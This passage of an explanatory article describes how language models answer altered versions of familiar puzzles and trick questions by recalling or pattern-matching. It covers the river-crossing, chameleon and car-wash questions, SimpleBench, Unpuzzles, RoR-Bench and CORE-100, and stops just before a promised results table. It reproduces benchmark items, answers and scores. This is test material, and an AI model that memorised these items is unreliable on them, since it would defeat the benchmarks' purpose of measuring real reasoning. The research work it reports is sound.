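# Why language models fail on problems that look familiar but require computation they do not carry out

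## How a language model produces an answer, and when it skips the computation

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them questions that have one correct answer and take some working out. A model can work out the answer, or it can produce what usually follows a question of that form. On common questions, both methods tend to give the same answer. The answers can differ when a problem shares its surface form (its wording, layout and type) with a common problem but requires different or longer work. The model may then write a fluent answer to the common problem, and it is hard to predict when this will happen.

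The strongest systems of late 2026 still fail in this way. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's First Exam* that the models behind recent advances on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics, can still fail at tasks that people find routine. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of a set of elementary questions correctly on a single attempt. Someone who asks one of these models fifty such questions should therefore expect one or two wrong answers, with no obvious way to tell which they are.

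### From text to answer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token is often a piece of a word or a group of up to three digits, so the model usually does not receive words letter by letter or numbers digit by digit. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the main training task as next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training repeats this over a very large body of text and adjusts the network's numerical weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model's training distribution is the range of texts and tasks in that body and how often each appears. Later stages of training reward answers that people or automatic checkers rate as good, but the model still produces those answers one predicted token at a time.

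One run of the network from input to next token is a forward pass. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token from the list, usually with some randomness, attaches it to the text and starts the next forward pass. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is therefore

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

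Each factor depends on everything to its left, so a bad early token makes a bad continuation more likely.

Each forward pass runs through the same number of layers in sequence, so the model does the same amount of serial work whether the question is easy or hard. Suppose the question is 47 × 36 and the model must reply with only the number. The first token of the answer, 1692, may be "169", so the model has to do nearly all of the multiplication in a single pass.

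A chain of thought eases the constraint by letting the model write intermediate steps before its answer and then read them back. To multiply 47 by 36, the model might write 47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282, and 1410 + 282 = 1692. Each line takes only a small calculation, and later passes start from its result. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) compares this to a person working on paper, with the growing text as the memory.

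A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, which can improve its performance considerably. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran the open model Gemma 4 31B with and without this written reasoning on *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 original problems. On an ability scale where the whole field of models spans about three units, Gemma scored 0.17 with a medium allowance of reasoning and −0.85 with none.

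Models can also pass work to other software. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, often a short program. Outside software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The arithmetic is then as reliable as any computer's, but the model must still set up the right calculation. A program that runs without error may calculate the wrong thing or nothing at all.

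### Three routes to an answer

When a model recalls an answer, it reproduces one from its training text. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three low-cost models on writing programs for 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles meant to be solved by computer. Some of the programs simply returned a fixed number. For problems 1 to 100, which people discuss heavily online, those numbers matched the published answer 44.3% of the time. From problem 401 onward, the rate was 0.1%. In both ranges the models returned numbers they had not computed, recalling the early answers and inventing the late ones. Other programs calculated a number only from the problem's position in the list, and none of their 792 attempts produced the correct answer.

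Estimation relies on rules of thumb, which usually lead to the right answer but don't guarantee it. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave the correct number of letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30 letters, but 17% of the time when there were 29. Counting one by one would work about equally well for both lengths. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to 30 being more common in ordinary text, which suggests that the output was at least partly a guess that favored familiar numbers.

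Models also use rules of thumb in their written working. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to pick the negation of a long logical formula from four options. Claude 3.7 began with the correct rules for negating "and", "or" and "if", then wrote that the formula was extremely complex and that it would "focus on the overall structure", and narrowed the options by their outline. Its response looks like a derivation but omits the steps that would have determined the answer.

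The remaining route is to carry out a procedure. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define a procedure as a series of states computed from a problem x, with s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, that halts at the first step k where a goal test H(x, sₖ) equals 1. Both the next operation and the number of steps depend on the results so far. A single forward pass has fixed depth, so it is poorly suited to work whose length is not set in advance, while a chain of thought can continue for as long as the problem requires. Unexecuted computation means the steps that a problem requires but the model does not carry out internally, in writing or with a tool.

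Whether a model works through a problem or completes a familiar pattern depends on its training as well as on the question. Nwadike and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The next problem of that type may require step-by-step work from the first model but only pattern completion from the second.

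A model can also mix the routes. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines how well rules of thumb explain the way models compare quantities, but leaves open the possibility that the same model also uses exact computation.

For these reasons a correct answer does not reveal how the model reached it. A puzzle about chameleons shows how loosely an answer can be connected to the working. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot. The usual proof finds a quantity that no meeting changes and shows that it rules out every single-coloured island. Malek and colleagues replaced 13 with 15 to make an altered puzzle, which is a well-known puzzle changed in a few words so that the well-known answer is wrong.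 The purple and yellow chameleons can now pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, answered yes, which would have earned full credit from a marker who saw only the final answer. But it reused the old proof. It computed the unchanging quantity, found that this did not exclude an all-maroon island, and concluded that the chameleons could reach one. That conclusion does not follow, and o1 never gave the one-line pairing that proves it.

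*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "fortuitous correctness" for a related accident, in which a reasoning step has a flawed premise but happens to reach the right conclusion. The paper is named for a more common problem with altered puzzles, in which a model confidently gives a memorized solution that no longer fits. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) observes that riddles raise the same difficulty, because their solutions circulate as widely as the riddles do.

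### The farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage

A farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat holds the farmer and only one item. Without the farmer present, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The puzzle goes back at least to a ninth-century manuscript, and its solution is on many web pages.

One can solve the puzzle by procedure, treating each arrangement of the farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage on the two banks as a state. There are 2⁴ = 16 states. In six of them the wolf can eat the goat or the goat can eat the cabbage, so ten are safe. The only safe first move is to take the goat across. The farmer then returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and fetches the goat. This plan takes seven crossings, the fewest possible. Swapping the wolf and the cabbage gives the other plan of the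 same length. A model that recalls the solution will write the same seven lines as one that searches the ten states, so nobody could tell from the answer to this version which method the model used.

If the boat can hold the farmer and all three items at once, and the rest of the text stays the same, the answer is a single crossing. The farmer never leaves the animals alone, so the eating rules never apply. In the notation above, the start and the goal are unchanged, the set of permitted moves is larger, and the halting test succeeds at s₁.

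The puzzle requires very little computation, but that computation has to begin with the clause about the boat. The rest of the text (the farmer, the wolf, the goat, the cabbage, who eats whom) matches thousands of training documents in which the goat then crosses first. The clause about the boat has the same meaning in nearly all of those documents, so next-token training on them does little to make a network's continuation depend on it. This is an inference from the training task, and no one has measured the effect for this puzzle, but it fits the errors on record.

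International Policy Digest's *The ‘Artificial Stubbornness’ of ChatGPT when Solving a Simple Puzzle* describes how an older, unspecified version of ChatGPT answered altered versions of the river-crossing puzzle. In one, the boat was 100 feet long and 10 feet wide, and the question no longer mentioned any limit on the load. ChatGPT still had the farmer take the goat across, return alone, and then take the wolf. In another, the farmer arrived at a river with the three items and a packed lunch, saw a picnic table and was hungry. ChatGPT again had him ferry the items across. These are single replies from an undated magazine article, so they illustrate the error but don't show how often any current model makes it.

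Another version gives the boat three separate, secure compartments and keeps the eating rules. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) includes the full wording, and *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) gives the intended answer, which is to put one item in each compartment and make one trip. The eating rules still hold but don't affect the answer, and keeping them makes this version look even more like the original.

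A related puzzle with numbers shows a model using two routes in a single answer. In the original version, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg must cross with 20 kg of supplies in a boat that carries 100 kg. Only the two lightest can share the boat, so getting each of the heavier two across takes four crossings, and one more brings over the light pair, for a total of nine. Malek and colleagues raised the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5, a 2024 model, correctly added up the load as 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit, but then wrote that they could not all go at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg. It then gave a plan with five crossings.

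Five is neither the old answer nor the new one. The plan sends the two heaviest people over together, 170 kg in all, which only the new limit allows, so the model did use the changed number. But it kept the familiar problem's method of shuttling back and forth, and the comparison of 290 with 300, which should have settled the problem, had no effect on the plan.

Changing a familiar problem can also increase the computation it requires. Patel and colleagues include a wolf, goat and cabbage problem with a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift while someone holds it. The weights make the textbook solution invalid, and a solver has to track five interacting constraints at once. A model that writes out the familiar seven-line solution fails on this version, which is harder than the original, and also on the trivial version with the big boat.

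### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call language models unpredictable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the same prompt succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Because the choice of tokens is random, two runs that begin with the same text draw different tokens at some point, and every forward pass after that processes different text. One run may produce the seven-crossing solution while the other writes a line about the size of the boat and continues from that. A single test result is weak evidence about a model that varies in this way, which is why Kelly and colleagues repeat each question.

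Or they may mean that near-identical problems get different results, which can happen without any randomness. Even if the software always takes the most probable token, a model may solve the puzzle with 13 purple chameleons every time and fail the one with 15 every time. Similarly, GPT-4 is reliable at counting 30 letters but poor at counting 29, though the two tasks look equally hard to a person.

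The third complaint is that users cannot guess from a model's successes where it will fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people generalize from a model's answer on one question to its likely performance on others. People's judgments were regular enough to predict, but they did not match the models' abilities. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A plausible reason is that impressive answers lead people to trust a model too much on related questions.

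A failure of this last sort can be perfectly repeatable. A model could send the goat across first in every one of a hundred runs, even though the boat has room for everyone. This will still surprise a user who has just watched the model solve the version with the dove.

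## Failures that users found and shared

Many people first learned of these failures from screenshots. Someone would ask a chat assistant an easy question, get a confident wrong answer and post it, and others would try the question on other assistants. Three such questions became especially well known.

### Strawberry, 9.11 and the car wash

The oldest example is the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, recall that even the largest models kept answering two. They date the first discussions of this error to around late 2023. The usual explanation is that models receive tokens instead of letters. GPT-4, for example, receives the word on its own as "str", "aw" and "berry".

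In July 2024 users began sharing versions of a second question, "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" OpenAI's GPT-4o and other leading assistants answered 9.11. As decimals, 9.9 is larger by 0.79, but in software versions, chapter numbers and dates, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Many texts that contain such pairs use the latter order, which is a plausible source of the error, though the screenshots users shared don't show whether it is the cause.

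The third question appeared in February 2026. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces it to a Mastodon post by a user named Kevin. The person asking wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" Kevin tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

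Opper, which sells access to many models through one gateway, then tested the question more systematically. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) describes sending the original wording to 53 models with no system prompt, the standing instructions an app normally places before a user's question. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five chose to drive every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 got it right on some runs, and 33 never did.

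The wrong answers mostly recommended walking because 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. That would be good advice for someone going to buy coffee. Some replies came close to recognizing that the car has to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, though the car would still be at home.

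People also get this question wrong. At Wunderlich's request, the data company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. But because the rest of the people chose to walk, a wrong answer is not by itself a sign of a failing peculiar to machines.

### After the publicity

By November 16, 2025, the most advanced models could correctly count the r's in "strawberry", but that day Rabe and colleagues took screenshots of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on slight variations of the question. Gemini miscounted when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis, and made-up words also caused errors. They write that such examples "were not hard to find", but they describe the ones they print as a selection from a few attempts and don't report how many of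 those attempts produced errors.

Rabe and colleagues think developers explicitly trained recent models on the famous letter-counting question, and cite screenshots from January 7, 2026. These are weak evidence of how the models were trained, because they show only model replies, not training data or a statement from a developer. A model that answers the famous version correctly but fails on a misspelling has probably not learned to count letters reliably. A developer may have deliberately added the question to its training material, or the model may have absorbed the answer from the many web pages that discuss it, and its replies would look much the same in either case.

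Publicity can also affect a model's answers after training has ended, through web search. In one of Opper's later polls the question ended "Should I walk to the car wash or take my car?", and all six models chose to take the car. One of them, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, had been right on only four of ten runs in Wunderlich's test. Its reply in the poll cited published coverage of the "AI car wash test" and described how models fail it, so the reply is poor evidence that the model worked out where the car needed to be. The new wording may also have helped, since "take my car" draws attention to the car.

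Models continued to disagree on the original question. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, recorded 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, another poll with nearly the same title, included 30 models and recorded 15 of 29 votes for driving. The two polls used different sets of models, so the difference in their results is weak evidence of whether models were improving.

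### How trick questions became a benchmark

Putting a fixed set of such questions to every model in the same way is less arbitrary than relying on screenshots. The best-known example is SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test that covers space and time, social situations and trick questions. Its author is Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained. An early version of the site described the questions as fully private, to keep them out of training data, and vetted by specialists with doctorates. The project has since released a public dataset too.

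According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. The standard prompt asks the model to think step by step and tells it that "you always pick the most realistic answer". Chat users normally give no such hint, so the scores may be higher than the same models would get in ordinary use.

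Early scores were low. Of the first 13 models the site tested, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 41.7%. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. A score below chance suggests that models tend to choose certain wrong options over the right one.

In an article for Freethink, the benchmark's author attributed the failures to language models modeling language, not reality. He added that performance might improve noticeably if other models checked the reasoning before an answer was given. Scores did rise quickly, though not necessarily for that reason. A November 2025 copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard has Gemini 3 Pro in first place with 76.4%. In June 2026 the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that Claude Fable had taken the lead with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%.

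Models then passed the human baseline of 83.7%. *SimpleBench* (2026), the browser company Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard on September 8, 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The site has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model.

The baseline itself is rough. It comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. If those answers are treated as independent, the standard error is

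√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025,

which gives a 95% interval from about 79% to 89%. Differences in ability among the nine people could make the true uncertainty larger. The early version of the site put human scores at 90% or more, a level that Fable 5.1 had not reached. The best models of September 2026 therefore perform at roughly the human level on these questions, and the data can't establish which side is ahead.

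The choice of questions also limits what a score means. The author wrote them to be hard for the models of the time, so a model that gets 13% of them wrong may be wrong far less often on questions people normally ask. Because the questions target weaknesses known when the test was written, a model with a high score may still have others.

### What a reported case can establish

A genuine screenshot proves that a certain failure can happen. One wrong count, for example, refutes the claim that a model always counts correctly. But a screenshot can't establish how often the failure occurs, since people share surprising errors and ignore routine successes. If a model gets a question wrong once in a hundred tries and 10,000 people ask it, about 100 of them will have a wrong answer to post, and the other 9,900 will have little reason to post anything. The 53-model test showed that the car wash failure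 was common. The original post couldn't show this because it reported only one answer from each of four assistants, and assistants that were right half the time could have given the same four wrong answers.

A single run can make a model look better or worse than it is. Of the 11 models that passed Wunderlich's single run, only five were right on all ten later runs. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong on all ten. Its first answer argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking 50 meters therefore pollutes more than driving. In the later runs it made much the same argument but concluded that one should walk. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong the first time and then right on six runs of ten. Even a perfect score on ten runs can be luck, since a model that is right 74% of the time will get ten out of ten about once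 in twenty attempts.

Reports often name a product but not the model behind it. Jo's account of the Mastodon post, for example, lists "Claude" without a version. When Wunderlich tested nine Claude models ten times each, Opus 4.6 was right in all ten runs and the other eight in none. A reader who learns only that Claude's answer was to walk can't tell whether the report applies to the model they use. Researchers can also omit this detail. Jo did not record the version of the DeepSeek model used for a preliminary prediction.

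A model's answer can also depend on its settings and on text added to the question. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was right in eight of ten runs, while the version that doesn't reason first was never right. Jo began the study after noticing that an interview-coaching app answered "drive" when standalone models said "walk". The app added several layers of instructions and background information to each question, which a screenshot of its answer would not have shown. Jo also changed the distance from 50 to 100 meters to match an existing test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed all 20 trials when given only the question.

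Scoring can also go wrong. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and marked any reply that discussed both as ambiguous. It reported a 0% success rate under every condition, even conditions where the model usually recommended driving, so the scores wrongly suggested that nothing helped.

A reported failure may also no longer occur by the time someone reads about it, as happened with the plain strawberry question. But newer models do not always improve on older ones. In another of Opper's polls, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "drive", although GPT-5.2 had been wrong on all ten of Wunderlich's repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly answered "walk", although Opus 4.6 had been right on all ten. Each newer model answered only once, and the later polls may have used different settings, so the apparent decline could be chance.

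A correct answer to a famous question is equally limited evidence of what a model can do. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models, one of which received information about the spelling of each token. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the model with spelling information correctly answered 3, while the other answered 2. The model with spelling information also did better on 2,450 other letter-counting questions, but it was right only 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other model.

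A reply also does not reveal its cause. Wunderlich concludes that the failing models had learned a rule that short distances mean walking and could not override it. The reasons the models gave fit that account, but may not be what produced their choices. Correct replies can also have more than one explanation. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may answer "drive" because it registers that the car must be there, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any such question. Asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card would distinguish the two, because that errand does not require the car.

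## Experiments that keep a familiar form and change the problem

A model may get a puzzle wrong because the puzzle is hard for it in any wording, or because it answered a more familiar question instead. Researchers try to tell which by giving the same model a well-known problem and an altered version of it. The topic, length and layout stay almost the same, so they can't explain much of any difference in the results.

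Comparing a model's results on the original and changed problems is most informative when the change makes the problem easier, as when the boat in the farmer's river-crossing puzzle has room for everyone. A model that works out its answers should do at least as well on the easier version, while one that recalls them should do worse.

A model may also do worse on the altered version because the new wording is clumsy or because it treats the change as a typing error. Some researchers therefore add a third version with the same logic as the altered puzzle but a setting that doesn't resemble any famous puzzle. If a model solves this version and fails the altered one, it can do the reasoning, but the familiar text interferes.

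### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed.

The researchers gave all 60 texts to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They ran every model without extended reasoning. Another model graded the replies against a list of acceptable answers, and a person who separately graded 240 of them mostly agreed with its grades. The grading model also recorded whether each reply reflected a literal reading of the text or a search for wordplay or some other unusual reading.

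The nine models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered riddles. About half the time, they answered an altered riddle as if there were a trick, which accounted for 90.8% of their errors on these riddles. The size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%.

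One hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. They showed the opposite pattern from the models, solving 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. They looked for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones, so they adjusted their approach to the question much more than most of the models did.

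To test whether memory was involved, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and Qwen3.5 reproduced 3%. Models that recited more riddles also tended to solve more of them.

Better recall of a riddle was a disadvantage on its altered version. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A model with an otherwise even chance on both would solve the original about 59% of the time and the altered version about 43% of the time. Even if the altered riddles were confusing, that would not obviously explain why models did worse on the ones whose originals they knew best.

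This is a correlation, and well-known riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. Remembering a riddle also doesn't force a model to give its original answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones.

### Logic puzzles made trivial

The altered chameleon puzzle comes from Unpuzzles, a set of 97 well-known puzzles with trivial versions that Malek and colleagues wrote by hand. They tested ten models, and four people graded the answers. Every model did worse on the trivial versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%, and o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%. The smallest drop was o3's, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

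The graders also found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the trivial versions. In 22 of those, o1 gave nearly the whole original solution and got the answer wrong.

For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers added a third version with the same logic as the trivial one but a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch clubs the way the chameleons changed color. Each Spurs fan can again pair with an Arsenal fan, so everyone can end up supporting Chelsea. Six of the nine models in this comparison scored as follows.

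| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better in the new setting than in the familiar one, by 5 to 19 points. The logic is the same in both, so this is good evidence that the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the failures. It did not cause all of them, since even the best model missed a fifth of the problems in the new setting. The smallest gains are uncertain, because five points on 64 puzzles is about three answers. In this subset, o3 did slightly better on the trivial versions than on the originals, so not every model shows the usual drop.

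Phantom Recall, by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, contains 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. In one variant of the water-jug puzzle, a man needs exactly 4 liters to escape, and a jug already holds that amount. He doesn't have to pour anything, but one example reply in the paper has him pour once.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the best of the eleven models they tested solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The researchers did not test the variants' logic in unfamiliar settings, so we can't tell from these scores how many of the errors came from recall and how many from the difficulty of the variants themselves.

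### Elementary problems in Chinese

The largest drops in performance come from schoolbook problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of written problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km per hour, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

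Seventeen people wrote the altered problems. They had to change the solution method, because models already cope well when only the numbers change. Other people then checked each original and altered pair for errors and ambiguity. Yan and colleagues gave the text problems to 23 models, five times each, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. Scores were 52 points lower on average on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%.

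Problems with no solution were especially hard. The altered written problems included 32 of these, of which o1 correctly identified 13.8% and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. A general tendency to treat every exercise as solvable would produce this result even if the models had not memorized any particular problem. But these cases explain little of the overall drop, since o1's score on the altered problems would still be only about 34% without them.

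The image problems also suggest recall. Many use famous optical illusions, and the altered question is about something the illusion doesn't affect. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63.2% and 38.2%. Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that the OpenAI models with the largest drops were much more likely to name the famous illusion. Recognizing it helped with the original question but seems to have drawn attention away from the altered one.

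Yan and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that it proves models recite instead of reasoning. Models that did well on the original problems also tended to do better on the altered ones (a correlation of about 0.72), so general ability still made a difference. RoR-Bench also has no third version with the same logic in an unfamiliar setting.

### Questions with an unstated requirement

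The car wash question resembles a common kind of question rather than a famous problem, but it has an unstated requirement that changes the answer. Researchers have since written many more questions of this type.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection has failed should google the problem or call the provider. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and its smaller version scored lowest, at 39.7%. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%.

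Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not formally test people on them. The number of runs is unclear, because the paper states that each model answered every question ten times but also that each model gave 300 replies in total, which is three per question. Changes of 26.7 points within a category of five questions fit three runs, since each change would then be a difference of only 4 replies out of 15.

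Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied what they call salience bias, in which conspicuous details lead a model to start calculating before it checks whether the task is possible. Their 1,145 requests all have an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refueling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that make it look like an ordinary planning problem.

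Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the problem and declining to give a plan in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Models succeeded less often on requests with more numbers. Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests repeatedly and kept versions that had made a strong model fail, so these figures do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

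Some replies mentioned the trap and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all cases. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the trap, but that figure leaves out the replies that recognized the trap and refused. Including those replies lowers the rate to about 56%.

The researchers then returned to cases of this kind from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time, which supports the view that the models had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. But the models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so the result doesn't establish whether they also had the knowledge in cases where they never identified a problem.

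### The car wash at fourteen distances

Correct answers to such questions are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues examined this by changing the distance to the car wash and measuring how strongly a model preferred each answer. They used seven open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read directly. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

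s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. They measured the score at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the car wash score would be below zero at every distance. If the need were only one consideration among others, the score would still change with distance, much as it does for coffee:

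s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift toward driving.

All seven models fit the second description. Each model's two curves had similar shapes, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower. For example, at 10 meters, Qwen3-32B had a score of 8.4 for a coffee shop and 4.9 for a car wash. The purpose of the trip affected its preference, but at a score of 4.9 it was still about 134 times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive". The shortest tested distance at which it preferred to drive to the car wash was 2 kilometers.

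Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 meters away. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Its curve had the same shape as the others but started lower. It only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, with a score of 0.9, so a modest shift produced the right answer. Someone who asked only the car wash question would have concluded that this model understood the requirement better than the others.

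Another test by Li and colleagues casts doubt on that conclusion. They gave 142 everyday questions with hidden requirements to 14 models and let the models answer freely. The models averaged 84.2% overall but 61.5% on questions where an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.7% on those questions, the second-lowest result.

The distance experiment required an immediate choice, so the models could not write out any reasoning. It shows how their preference for an answer depends on distance and purpose under that condition, but they could reach a different answer in a longer reply. The experiment also doesn't identify what happens inside the network.

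### Testing whether the requirement makes a difference

Li and colleagues ask each question twice, once with the hidden requirement and once without it. Their benchmark, CORE-100, contains 100 minimal pairs. Each pair has two versions of a question that differ by one small edit, which reverses the correct answer. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", and the answer changes because a couch is too heavy to carry home on foot but a lamp usually isn't.

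Each question has two options. One satisfies the requirement, such as using a vehicle for the couch, and can be called the cautious option. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses it when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses it after the edit removes the requirement. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R.

Suppose a model answers each version of the couch question seven times. If it chooses the vehicle all seven times for the couch and once for the lamp, then S = 7/7 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. If it chooses the vehicle every time for both, S = 0. In the second case, the model has a perfect score on the couch version, but the object made no difference to its choice.

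This is why accuracy on trick questions alone can flatter a model. In a set made up only of questions where the cautious option is right, a model that always chooses that option scores 100%. A fairer measure gives equal weight to the two versions:

B = ½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2.

The always-cautious model gets B = 50%, the same as guessing. Subtracting B from accuracy on the trick questions gives

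p_A − B = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)].

The first term in the brackets is how often the model applies a requirement that the problem doesn't have, and the second is how often it misses a requirement that the problem does have. Testing only with trick questions therefore overstates performance whenever the first error is more common than the second.

To check that the edits reversed the answer, Li and colleagues had five people judge every version of each question and required at least four to agree on the best option. Two others checked that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate pairs, 100 made it into the benchmark. The researchers then tested ten models seven times on each version. The results for four of the models and for the human judges are below.

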